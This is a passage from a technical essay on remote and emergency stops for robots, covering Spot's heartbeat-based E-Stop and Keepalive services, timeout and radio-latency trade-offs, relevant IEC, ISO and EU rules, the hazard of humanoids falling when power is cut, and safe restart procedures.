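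Pressing the button still sends a stop message, because this is faster while the link works. IEC 62745, the standard for wireless controls on machinery, calls this an active stop and uses "passive stop" for one that results from the absence of a valid signal. In the 2017 edition (IEC, 2017), a signal is valid only if it passes the receiver's error checks and carries the right address, so neither radio noise nor another robot's heartbeat will keep the robot moving.

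### Spot's E-Stop service

The heartbeat signal used by Spot, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, is well documented. The company's *E-Stop Service* describes three steps a developer must complete before the motors can receive power.

The first step is configuration. A program on a tablet or computer sets the number of endpoints, which are programs outside the robot that can stop it, and how long each may go without contacting the robot. Setting a configuration removes all earlier endpoints and has the same effect as an endpoint ordering an immediate power cut, so it should not be done while the robot is walking. In the second step, registration, each endpoint takes its place in the configuration.

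The third step, check-in, is the heartbeat. The robot answers each check-in with a new number, called a challenge. The next check-in must return that challenge and its one's complement, which is the same number with every binary digit flipped. If the challenge ends in 00101101, its complement ends in 11010010. An endpoint's first check-in always fails because it has no challenge to answer yet, but the robot's error message supplies one. A wrong answer does not reset the timer.

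This exchange catches faults that a simpler heartbeat would miss. If a faulty transmitter repeated one message forever, or a congested network delivered every message two seconds late but at regular intervals, a robot that checked only for gaps between messages would not detect the fault. A correct answer to a fresh challenge shows that the endpoint received the robot's latest message, processed it and replied in time.

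Each check-in also carries one of three stop levels, and the robot obeys the most restrictive level it receives from any endpoint.

| Level | What Spot does | Nearest stop category |
|---|---|---|
| NONE | Allows motor power, but does not switch it on | – |
| SETTLE_THEN_CUT | Tries to stop and sit down, then cuts motor power | 1 |
| CUT | Cuts motor power at once, so a standing robot drops | 0 |

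The motors can have power only while four conditions hold:

- the robot has a valid configuration;
- every endpoint in it has registered;
- every endpoint has checked in with the level NONE;
- no endpoint has been silent for longer than its timeout.

If an endpoint sends no signal by a first deadline, the robot tries to sit down. According to an interface file from Boston Dynamics (2022), the power is cut at a second deadline, by default about three to four seconds later, whatever the robot's posture. This gives the robot a chance to avoid a fall but doesn't let it delay the power cut indefinitely.

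The robot's firmware, its lowest layer of software, verifies the communications of one special endpoint, so this check runs at a lower level than the programs that plan the robot's route. But the endpoint's timeout can be set as high as 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. With a timeout that long, the heartbeat would not be useful, even though the developer would have met all four conditions.

A fast heartbeat does not prove that anybody is watching. Boston Dynamics' *Estop*, the reference page for Spot's programming library, documents a helper that checks in periodically without human involvement, so the check-ins continue even if the supervisor leaves. Only a hold-to-run control, which a person has to keep pressed, shows that somebody is there, but one person cannot hold down twenty of these controls at once.

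### Running Spot without the service

Up to software version 3.2, Spot's motors would not power on without the E-Stop service. Since version 3.3, the robot can run without it. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a newer function that controls what the robot does when it loses contact. According to the company's *Spot Release Notes*, this function left its trial phase with version 4.1.0, and the robot, its tablet and the Orbit fleet software use it.

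Keepalive lets a program set a policy, a list of timed actions. In Boston Dynamics' example, the robot records an event after 10 seconds without a check-in, begins an automatic return after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot could walk 15 metres before the policy triggered its first action. It would then spend up to ten seconds returning with nobody in contact. This policy is reasonable for avoiding the loss of a robot in a tunnel, but it would do little to protect a person in front of the robot.

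Developers can set much shorter times, but they can also choose not to set a policy. Registering an E-Stop endpoint creates a matching policy automatically, and developers may delete that too. This freedom is reasonable because an inspection robot that stopped at every gap in reception could not inspect a basement. But if a risk assessment relies on the remote stop to protect people, the robot must not be able to keep moving after it loses contact. A buyer can no longer assume that a Spot will stop when this happens, and should test it by switching off the controller while the robot walks in an empty space.

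Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends controlling Spot with short-lived movement commands that the controlling program keeps resending, so a robot under manual control stops if the program crashes. This does not help when Spot is running an autonomous mission stored on the robot, because the mission needs no new commands. Spot can also have several hardware and software emergency stops, any one of which prevents the motors from being powered.

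### A heartbeat inside the robot

Husarion's Panther, a wheeled robot for developers, instead runs its heartbeat inside the robot. Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes an Emergency Management Unit, a circuit that constantly exchanges messages with the built-in computer. If these messages stop, the unit immediately halts the motors and latches the emergency stop.

This protects against a crashed computer, a likely fault on a robot with experimental software, but not against a lost radio link. The built-in computer can keep running normally and driving the robot after the operator's connection drops. For that case, Husarion provides a remote emergency stop input. The input is a closed circuit, and opening it stops the robot. A suitable radio receiver can open the circuit when its own heartbeat signal fails, and the robot then responds as if someone had pressed the red button on its rear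 panel.

Small switches inside the robot control how the unit's latch resets. In the default position, the built-in computer can reset the latch with a command once the cause of the stop has gone. The second position also requires someone to press and release the physical button. In the third, the latch resets by itself, which Husarion describes as the least safe option.

The default is convenient in a laboratory, but it lets the computer that runs the planning software clear an emergency stop. The second position is better for a robot with an AI agent that can call the reset command. Husarion also tells users to trigger and reset the stop after every change of settings, which is good advice for any robot with configurable safety functions.

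### How long a silence to allow

Every heartbeat needs a timeout, which is the longest the robot will go without a signal before it brakes. With a timeout of three seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 4.5 metres before it reacts to a lost link, and braking adds about another half metre. With a timeout of 0.3 seconds, it travels 45 centimetres before braking.

A very short timeout causes needless stops, because radio links lose messages all the time. Suppose a station sends 20 messages a second and the link loses 1% of them at random. If the robot stops after two missing messages in a row, it will stop about 170 times a day. If it stops only after six, it will stop less than once in a thousand years. But if the link loses 10% of messages, even the six-message limit will stop the robot about one and a half times a day.

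Real losses come in runs rather than at random. A robot behind a steel rack loses every message until it comes out again, so designers need to measure the longest gaps on the actual route. Needless stops also reduce safety, because staff who have to rescue a robot ten times a day will look for a way to lengthen or bypass the timeout.

*Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a remote emergency stop, built from parts costing less than €90, for a tracked rescue robot. The handset sends its state 20 times a second over two short-range radio systems, and about nine times a second over a slower one with a different signal. The robot stops if it receives nothing over any of the three for 300 milliseconds. The team switched the stop state a thousand times in each of five settings and timed how long the robot took to restore motor power.

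In *Converging Safety and Security*, Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026) tested networks for factory use in an office with other Wi-Fi networks running, timing 10,000 message cycles per configuration. Their safety protocol, like Spot's challenge, requires a request and a reply. This exchange nearly doubled the average delay on private 5G.

| Link | Average delay | Longest delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
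| Short-range radio, 12 m with a clear view | 8 ms | 29 ms | Fabian and colleagues |
| Short-range radio, 12 m through a stone wall | 33 ms | 128 ms | Fabian and colleagues |
| Ethernet cable | 4 ms | 10 ms | Beuster and colleagues |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5–6 ms | 90 ms | Beuster and colleagues |
| Private 5G network | 27–31 ms | 61 ms | Beuster and colleagues |

Beuster and colleagues prefer private 5G for safety functions because its longest delays are shorter, even though its average delay is much worse. They are right that the worst case should decide the timeout. But for a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, the difference between longest delays of 90 and 61 milliseconds is only about four centimetres of travel. A test of 10,000 messages also covers little more than eight minutes of a heartbeat sent 20 times a second, so it cannot rule out a long gap once a day.

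Robots on pavements usually have to use public mobile networks, and the best measurements of delay on these networks come from remote driving. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a median delay of 318 milliseconds on 4G and 311 on 5G from the remote steering wheel to the vehicle. The network may account for little of this. In one district of Luxembourg City, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found a round trip of about 28 milliseconds and no lost messages. A stop command can therefore be late even on an excellent network if it has to pass through slow software on the vehicle.

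These tests covered small areas. A robot that travels across a city also has to switch between base stations, which can delay its messages. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) examined this among other causes of delay. Using two kinds of network helps. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found that where short-range roadside radio and a mobile network were both available, messages sent by radio arrived before their mobile-network copies more than 96% of the time. It recommends mobile coverage as the fallback.

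A designer can also reduce the trade-off by making the robot respond in two stages. Suppose the warehouse robot slows to 0.5 metres per second after 0.3 seconds without a signal and stops after one second. It comes to rest about 1.1 metres from where it lost the link, compared with 2.1 metres if it keeps full speed until the one-second timeout. Short gaps then delay the robot slightly, but nobody has to go and rescue it.

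### Safety-rated stops and app buttons

Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint* provides a sample program with a red STOP button and a green Release button on a computer screen. Such a button can work well for years, but the phone or laptop running it may be locked, updating or out of battery, and nobody knows how often its software fails to pass on a click. The maker of a safety-rated wireless stop, by contrast, has to show how reliably the whole function works, from the button to the output that stops the machine.

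The draft second edition of IEC 62745, which IEC (2025) circulated for voting, sets a minimum of performance level c with a category 3 design, or SIL 1 with tolerance of one fault. It requires an automatic stop and at least one stop that a person can trigger with a dedicated control. It also notes that a wireless emergency stop cannot be a machine's only emergency stop, so the robot still needs a button on its body. The text may change before publication, which the standards bodies expect in June 2027.

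Both editions limit how often a corrupted message may pass as valid, a target that ordinary apps don't have. The hourly rate must stay below 1% of the dangerous failure rate specified for the stop function, which is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at the weak end of level c. A heartbeat of 20 messages a second makes 72,000 messages an hour, so fewer than one message in about 2.4 trillion may be corrupted and still accepted as valid, even if the radio corrupts one bit in every thousand.

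The standard also says the robot must not start moving just because the handset has reconnected. Its receiver must first get a neutral message, one without any movement command, and then the operator must act deliberately, for example by releasing a joystick and pushing it again. Otherwise, if the operator held the joystick forward throughout the outage, the robot would start moving as soon as the signal returned.

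Using a certified handset doesn't make the whole stop system certified. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) connected industrial safety equipment to a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, through PROFIsafe. This safety protocol adds counters, checksums and a timeout to ordinary network traffic. They broke the connection in four ways, including switching off the Wi-Fi access point and disconnecting an antenna. The robot stopped in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials.

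The timeout was at most 192 milliseconds, so the robot's own movement took up most of the stopping time. The message also went to the G1's ordinary computer, which has no safety rating. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no performance level for the complete system, although the equipment outside the robot could reach the highest one.

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 already requires remote-controlled machinery to stop when it no longer receives a signal. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Directive from 20 January 2027, keeps this rule. Under the Regulation, such machines must stop automatically and immediately if no validation signal arrives within a specified time (European Union, 2026). The law doesn't set that time, so the manufacturer must choose it. The machine must also respond only to signals from the intended control units.

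Under the regulation, a remote supervisor may stop or start an autonomous mobile machine or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Read literally, this condition would prevent a remote stop when the camera fails, which may be when the supervisor needs it. Manufacturers can avoid the problem by making the robot stop by itself when the video feed fails.

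### Blocked stops and false stops

An attacker can interfere with a remote stop by blocking a real one or triggering a false one. A heartbeat prevents an attacker from keeping the robot running by jamming alone, but it lets anyone who jams the radio halt the robot. For a slow robot on wheels, a heartbeat is usually the right choice, except in places such as the middle of a road.

An attacker would have to imitate the heartbeat to keep a robot moving against its operator's will. Ordinary error checks don't prevent this, because they are meant to detect accidental damage and anyone can calculate them. The one's complement in Spot's check-in doesn't prevent it either, because anyone can flip the bits. The check-in shows only that an endpoint is responding, so a separate login has to establish whose endpoint it is.

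A secure heartbeat needs a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short code for each message. It also needs a counter or a fresh challenge, so that an attacker can't replay recorded heartbeats. The draft of IEC 62745 grades wireless controls by their protection against jamming and replay. Another draft European standard, prEN 50742, sets security levels for safety functions. Level 0 is for isolated systems that need no special measures, and level 3 is for highly connected systems that face sophisticated attackers.

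In tests by Beuster and colleagues, the computing for this protection added only 0.36 milliseconds on the radio link to the sensors. The longer messages were a bigger problem because they reduced the number of devices a radio channel could serve, from eight without safety functions to four with them, and to two once the messages also carried a security code. A factory that wants many wireless stop buttons may therefore have to buy more radio equipment or accept a slower heartbeat. Leaving out the security code to save capacity would be a mistake on any network that outsiders can reach.

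### Stopping a whole fleet

A provider with a thousand delivery robots may want a command that stops all of them, for instance if a software update makes them misread kerbs. Without one, operators would have to stop the robots one at a time while the rest kept driving.

The same command also allows a single mistake or stolen password to stop the whole fleet. If 1% of the thousand robots are crossing a road when it arrives, ten stop in traffic at once. A heartbeat can have the same effect by accident, because if all the robots rely on one server, they all stop when it fails. Separate servers for each district would limit the damage, provided that they do not share a login system or receive the same faulty update at the same time.

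A normal stop is better for most fleet-wide problems because each robot can leave the road before it parks. An immediate stop for every robot should still be available when the driving itself is dangerous. Requiring a second person to approve an immediate fleet-wide stop would protect against mistakes and stolen passwords but would add some delay. An operator should never need that approval to stop a single robot.

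Restarting robots remotely requires stricter limits than stopping them. After a fleet-wide stop, some robots will have people leaning over them, and one may have its wheel on somebody's foot. A single command to reset all thousand robots would start them without anyone having checked that it was safe. If checking each robot takes five minutes, the fleet needs more than 80 hours of operators' time, which the provider has to plan for before it builds the fleet-wide stop.

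## Robots that fall when power is cut

Every emergency stop described so far ends by cutting power to the motors. A wheeled robot without power stays upright, and at worst it rolls or blocks an aisle. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power can drop it on the person who pressed the button. Ding and colleagues, the Siemens engineers who tested the Unitree G1, call this the "fail-passive gap". Machine safety standards are based on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless, which isn't true of a robot that has to balance.

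### How a balancing robot falls

Suppose a humanoid robot is stacking boxes beside a worker. It weighs 68 kilograms, its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, and it is 163 centimetres tall. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, gives that height as the average for current models.

The simplest model of such a robot is an inverted pendulum, with all the mass at one point on top of a stiff rod that pivots at the floor. Once the rod leans by a small angle θ, gravity increases the lean with an acceleration of (g/h)θ, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and h is the height of the mass. The lean therefore grows exponentially, with a time constant of

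τ = √(h/g) = √(0.9/9.81) ≈ 0.3 seconds

Each further 0.3 seconds multiplies the lean by about 2.7. A robot that starts at rest with a lean of one degree, which nobody would notice, is leaning by ten degrees after 0.9 seconds. The model gives these times from the loss of power to the floor:

| State when the power goes | Time to reach the floor |
|---|---|
| Standing still, leaning 1° | 1.6 s |
| Standing still, leaning 5° | 1.1 s |
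| Upright, walking at 1 m/s | 0.7 s |

These times assume stiff legs. If the joints go limp, the knees fold and the robot collapses faster. It can't fall faster than free fall, which takes 0.43 seconds from 0.9 metres.

The fall releases the energy that the robot had because of its height:

E = mgh = 68 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 600 joules

This is more than ten times the energy of the 40-kilogram delivery robot moving at 6 kilometres per hour. The robot's centre of mass is still about ten centimetres above the floor when it is lying down, which reduces the figure by about 70 joules. The falling robot's head would hit the floor at roughly 7 metres per second.

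If a worker is standing one metre away, the robot's head hits them at chest height, about 1.3 metres above the floor, at roughly 3 metres per second. Only about a fifth of the 600 joules has been released by then. The rest is released if the worker falls underneath the robot. Someone kneeling at a shelf, or a small child, could take most of the energy in a single impact. Stepping out of the way is hard because a person who isn't expecting a fall needs about a second to react, and by then the robot may be on the floor.

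As an illustration, Prather and Keller suggest treating the area a robot could fall into as a circle around it, with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction it is moving. For this robot the circle covers more than eight square metres, and few warehouse aisles have that much free space.

### Ways to bring the robot to rest

Designers can avoid the problem by putting the robot's upper body on a wide wheeled base, which is usually the better choice on flat floors. A robot that needs legs can stop in several ways.

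| Way of stopping | What must still work | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | Nothing | The robot falls unless it is already sitting or lying |
| Stop walking and keep balancing | Sensors, computer, motors and battery, for as long as it stands | A crash, a hard push or an empty battery brings it down |
| Kneel or sit, then cut the power | The same parts, for a few seconds | It loses its balance on the way down, or kneels on somebody |
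| Fall in a controlled way | The same parts, for about a second | It falls towards a person |
| Lock the joints | Brakes that clamp without power | It topples in one piece |

A robot walking at speed v can come to rest only if it puts a foot about v × τ ahead of its centre of mass, at a spot called the capture point. At 1 metre per second, this point is 30 centimetres ahead, beyond the toes of the foot the robot is standing on. The robot therefore has to take at least one more step after the button is pressed, because it will fall if it freezes in mid-stride.

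Ding and colleagues chose a balanced standstill as the safe state for their G1. They say only that it resembles a category 1 stop, because they had not established whether or when the robot finally removes power. If the motors stayed powered indefinitely, it would be a category 2 stop, which cannot serve as an emergency stop. Standing under power is a good protective stop while somebody walks past, but a poor way to leave a robot for an hour, particularly one with a 90-minute battery.

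Whether the robot can reach a standstill also depends on when the stop is triggered. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines V(x) as the probability that a stop triggered in state x succeeds. A stop succeeds if the robot reaches a set standing pose within a time limit, without falling, hitting anything forbidden or overextending a joint. With a threshold of 0.99, for example, a state counts as stoppable if at least 99% of stops from it would succeed.

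Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with so many joints, so the team trained a neural network to estimate it. They recorded the states of a real robot at work, loaded them into a simulator, triggered the stop from each one and noted whether it succeeded. Most states were easy, so the method, called PRISM, repeatedly samples more states where the network's predictions are worst. For a fixed amount of simulation, this reduced the most dangerous error, calling a state stoppable when it isn't. The team then ran the network on a real G1.

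Such a monitor can stop the robot before it gets into a state it cannot stop from. It could also delay a stop until the robot has both feet on the ground. This is sensible when the robot's own software triggered the stop, but if a person pressed the button, the delay needs a short, fixed limit. The estimate is valid only for the task and stopping motion used in training, so if the robot was trained to carry boxes, the estimate is untested for carrying a ladder.

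A robot that kneels or sits before its power is cut can hold that position without software. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes a similar stop, in which the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over. Boston Dynamics' Spot also has a stop level that makes it sit before cutting the power. If kneeling lowers the example robot's centre of mass to 0.5 metres, its remaining potential energy drops to about 330 joules, and its shins and feet give it a much wider base. However, the robot needs a clear, fairly level patch of floor, which it won't have on a staircase.

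Springs can lock the joints without electricity, but Prather and Keller warn that a locked pose must in general be assumed to be unstable. If the example robot locked while standing squarely, with its centre of mass 10 centimetres behind its toes, a steady push of about 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag) at a height of 1.3 metres would tip it over. Locking therefore works best after the robot has knelt. An overhead line can hold up a locked or limp robot, but the robot can then go only where the line goes. Prather and Keller mention gantries for the same purpose in hazardous areas.

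### Falling on purpose

When a fall is unavoidable, a robot can only influence how it lands, and to do so it must detect the fall early enough. *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots*, a 2023 study, calls the interval between prediction and fall the lead time, and describes a neural network trained to estimate it for a Digit robot standing still.

*Standing Tall* (2025) used a three-part version of this method on a Digit robot 1.6 metres tall and weighing 48 kilograms. The first part identifies faults that will lead to a fall, the second classifies the lead time as under one second, one to two seconds, or longer, and the third gives a finer estimate if it is under one second. The network uses the last ten data points, recorded at about 40 per second and covering a quarter of a second. A falling robot's lean can double in that time. A shorter window would allow a faster response but would misclassify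 more stumbles as falls, and a robot that drops to the floor unnecessarily is also hazardous.

*SafeFall* (2025) keeps its protective program dormant until a predictor classifies a fall as unavoidable. The program then takes control of the whole body. Tests on a full-scale G1 included falls backwards, sideways and forwards off a step, and one in which a rope tripped the robot while it ran at 3 metres per second. The robot fared significantly better than in unprotected falls.

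*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combined padding with learned falling motions. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, often failed to find a stable solution. When trained to imitate demonstrated falls, the robot learned to turn so that its padded parts landed first. It completed repeated trials without structural damage, but its developers say it needs larger and more varied sets of demonstrations to cope with many kinds of fall. Padding may also help people, because if it compresses by five centimetres instead of one, the average force of the impact is a fifth as large.

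But this research mostly aims to save the robot. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that people who fall will sacrifice an arm to protect the head, whereas the owner of a commercial robot doesn't want any part to break. The training rewards reflect the owner's goal, and a robot rewarded only for landing undamaged would not learn to avoid landing on a person, since a person is softer than concrete. Prather and Keller propose testing whether a robot can fall in a predetermined direction, away from anyone nearby. That would be more useful to the worker, though it wouldn't help if there were people on every side.

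Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, trained a single program to prevent falls, soften them and get the robot up again. Their G1 robot turned a sudden loss of balance into a sideways fall, cushioned it with an arm, then stood up. Standing up automatically is convenient after a stumble but would be dangerous after an emergency stop, because people may be leaning over the robot, so the latch has to block that motion as well.

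### What Agility Robotics has built

*Built for the Real World*, from the American company Agility Robotics, explains that the third generation of its Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, and found that communication problems between the controller and the robot could make Digit fall. The usual rule for remote stops is that the machine must stop when it loses the signal, so a lost signal could now cause a fall that injured someone.

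Agility next moved a safety controller into the robot. It also added a category 1 stop, which works even when communication fails, and a pendant that staff can use to intervene. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the controller is rated performance level d. That rating covers the controller's safety functions, not Digit's ability to stay upright while it stops. Agility did not consider these measures enough and kept every deployed robot behind physical barriers.

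The rest of the industry was no further along. At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots" (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wise used the term for robots that can share a space with people without handling the same objects. Wise also complained that the industry lacked even a basic red stop button.

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. It uses cameras, other sensors and AI to detect people, then avoids them, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Digit 5 also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves.

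Kneeling here is a protective stop, and it also makes a later emergency stop much safer, because a robot already on its knees releases far less energy when its power is cut. Of all the designs shown so far, this is the most convincing solution to falling, provided the robot kneels in time.

Suppose Digit 5 takes 0.2 seconds to detect a person and two seconds to kneel, and the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The person covers 3.5 metres before the robot is down. To finish kneeling before they come within its falling distance of about 1.6 metres, the robot has to detect them from about five metres away. A person who comes round a blind corner two metres away would be within falling distance after a quarter of a second. Slowing down near corners, or kneeling less often but in better places, might reduce the risk more than faster sensors would.

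The available figures don't show how well the manoeuvre works. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports more than 65,000 operating hours and nine customer sites, but no stopping times or numbers of trials. Those hours came from robots that had to work behind barriers, so they are evidence of Digit's endurance but not of how it behaves when somebody walks up to it. Digit 5 can also carry about 23 kilograms, up from 16. A load that heavy, held one metre above the floor, adds more than 200 joules of energy to a fall and shifts the robot's balance as it tries to kneel.

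Customers will be able to stop the robot immediately with an optional pendant from FORT Robotics, a safety equipment company. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026), so ordinary customers have not yet used its barrier-free design.

### Is it an emergency stop if it needs software?

On a wheeled robot, the emergency stop works at a level below the AI because nobody can prove that the AI will act safely. A balancing robot seems to be an exception, since it falls when power is cut and a controlled stop needs software to make it kneel. If that software has frozen or caused the dangerous movement, the controlled stop may do nothing. By this reasoning, only a direct power cut counts as an emergency stop.

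The work of Ding and colleagues supports the objection. They compared their robot cell with a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines. In that design, the button circuit fails dangerously about 0.9 times per billion hours, and the safety controller about 5 times. Two contactors cut the power, and engineers know how to rate those too. On the humanoid, balancing software takes the place of the contactors, and it has no rating.

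The usual solution is to stop the robot in two stages, similar to Spot's two deadlines. The software starts lowering the robot, and a separate safety controller cuts the power when a timer runs out, regardless of what the software is doing.

If the software failed to bring the robot down safely in one stop out of twenty, which would be a bad record, a two-stage stop would cause one fall in twenty stops, while cutting power immediately as the robot walked would cause a fall every time. Requiring a stop that doesn't use software would therefore make a fall, the hazard that distinguishes this machine, almost certain.

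The drawback is the delay when the first stage fails. With a three-second timer, a robot that doesn't respond to the command can walk another three metres at 1 metre per second, or keep pressing somebody against a shelf. The safety controller can shorten this delay by monitoring the descent and cutting the power early if the robot hasn't begun to slow after, say, half a second. It could also remove torque from the arms at once and leave only the legs powered, although many robots use their arms to balance.

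If the battery went flat or was disconnected, the robot would skip the first stage, so it needs a reserve power supply. If kneeling takes two seconds at 500 watts, it uses 1,000 joules, about 2% of the energy in a phone battery. The reserve can therefore be small, but it would have to deliver this energy much faster than a phone battery can.

The two-stage stop thus keeps software from running the robot indefinitely, but it only partly protects people from being crushed. If the robot is still upright when the timer runs out, the final power cut won't protect someone beneath it. That person's safety depends on the software having worked, and the twelve stops in which Ding and colleagues halted their G1 are too few to show how often it will. Even if all twelve were flawless, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Until someone measures that rate properly, people need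 to stay out of falling distance of a standing robot.

### The standard in preparation

No published ISO standard covers the problem of robots falling when power is cut. According to the 2025 proposal for a new one, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, ISO 10218 excludes the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, on personal care robots, does not cover industrial use. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

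In June 2026 the text was a committee draft, with two rounds of voting left before publication. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. The standard should therefore appear around the middle of 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that it began in January 2026. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China has drafted a separate plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028.

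ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It will not cover homes, shops or pavements, or humanoids whose speed and direction a person controls entirely by remote, although such humanoids fall just as easily. A second part, on installing the robots it covers, will follow.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to work without fences within 18 months, which could be before the standard is published. Koetsier also warns that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot will behave in the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe.

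The IEEE study group's report is a plan for writing several standards. It covers how to classify humanoids, how to measure their stability and how they should interact with people. Under the plan, ASTM, another standards body, would develop the test methods, IEEE the performance measures and ISO the safety limits. The proposed tests include pushing a standing robot, walking it over uneven ground, loading it with different weights and making it fall on purpose. Testers would record measurements such as the force the robot withstands and how often it falls.

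Prather and Keller also point out that stopping a humanoid can conflict with existing rules, most of which require that a stop not introduce new hazards. A humanoid may have to take a step or swing an arm to stop, and either could hit someone. They conclude that a rating in failures per hour is poorly suited to such a stop, because its success depends on the robot's posture and surroundings even when no part has failed. A success rate per stop would fit better.

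### How strict the rules should be

Experts disagree about how much the new standard should prescribe. Prather and Keller want specific requirements with numbers, and criticise current rules for requiring mobile robots to avoid instability without specifying how much is acceptable. Novanta, which makes robot components and takes part in the ISO working group, warns against overly prescriptive requirements because AI-driven control is changing quickly. It wants the standard to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them.

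These positions are closer than they seem, since a rule can set a numerical limit on falls and leave the method open. It could require, for instance, that a robot carrying its heaviest load make 3,000 stops from full walking speed without falling. That would show with 95% confidence that it falls in fewer than one in a thousand such stops. At one stop a minute, the test takes 50 hours, which is short enough for a manufacturer to repeat after each major software update. Prather and Keller admit that nobody has shown how well such tests predict performance in real work, so the test would have to include slopes, shoves and stops in mid-step.

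In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, the chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues that cutting power to a walking humanoid may do more harm than the original hazard. He wants robots to assess the situation and then slow down, change route or pause, and to use what the article calls "brutal stop conditions" less often. FORT sells safety systems of this kind, but physics supports his argument because a walking humanoid needs power to keep its balance.

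Graded responses should make emergency stops less frequent, but they are a poor reason to relax the rules for those stops, because they use the same sensors and software that may have failed when somebody reaches for the button. If a standard let manufacturers count graded responses in place of an independent final power cut, a worker pinned by a malfunctioning robot would have no sure way to remove the force.

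## Returning a stopped robot to normal operation

Cutting the power stops the motors but doesn't remove the robot's weight or fix the fault that caused the trouble. If the delivery robot has halted with its wheel on a pedestrian's foot, someone still has to free the foot, find out why the robot turned so sharply and decide whether it may drive on. The safest way to do this is to take the robot through a fixed sequence of states, each with a condition that must be met before it moves to the next.

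| State | Condition for moving on | Who decides | What may move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped and latched | Somebody has taken charge of the scene | The nearest trained person or the remote operator | Nothing |
| People secured | Nobody is under, inside or touching the robot | Somebody who can see every side of it | Only what rescuers move |
| Cause identified | The cause is known and gone, or under control | The service provider, with the manufacturer if software is at fault | Nothing |
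| Reset | The latch is open and the safety functions work | A trained person, normally at the robot | Nothing |
| Restart command | A separate, deliberate command arrives | An operator with a clear view | The robot, slowly |
| Checked operation | The robot has repeated the failed manoeuvre without trouble | The operator | The robot, at reduced speed |

Rescue comes before diagnosis because an injured person shouldn't have to wait for an engineer. Diagnosis comes before the reset because a reset can clear the error messages that would explain the stop. If the robot stopped because a plastic bag blew in front of its scanner, it can pass through all six states in seconds without help. A person should approve each step if the robot touched somebody or somebody pressed the emergency stop button.

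### Why the reset must not start the robot

The person who resets an emergency stop usually has a hand on the robot. If releasing the button started the motors, they would be the first in the way, and they might not see a child on the far side of the robot. A bystander might also twist the button, thinking it would free the wheel.

A separate start command gives people a second chance to notice somebody in danger. If each check misses a person one time in a hundred, two independent checks will both miss that person one time in ten thousand. An operator who looks twice from the same spot gains much less, so it helps to walk round the robot between checks.

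Like ISO 13850, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), separates releasing an emergency stop from restarting the machine. Releasing the stop may "only permit restarting". Restarting after any stoppage normally requires a voluntary action on a control meant for that purpose.

However, two provisions relax these rules for mobile robots. First, the section on stopping, which contains the rule about releasing the button, does not apply to the travelling function, which for most robots means the wheels. The rule on restarting and the ban on unexpected starts still cover the wheels. Second, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. Without this provision, a delivery robot would need an operator's permission to continue every time it stopped for a pedestrian. But the robot relies on its own sensors and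 software to detect hazards, so automatic restarts are suitable only when it has touched nobody and has tracked the person until they were clear.

Someone restarting a robot remotely may not see a worker in a blind spot. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* describes a stop system from IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, that requires a manual reset for this reason. For a robot on a pavement, a manual reset may mean sending a technician across the city while the robot blocks the way. A reasonable compromise is to allow remote resets after a protective stop without contact, if the cameras show every side of the robot. After an emergency stop or any contact, someone would have to reset the robot in person.

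### Freeing a person with the power off

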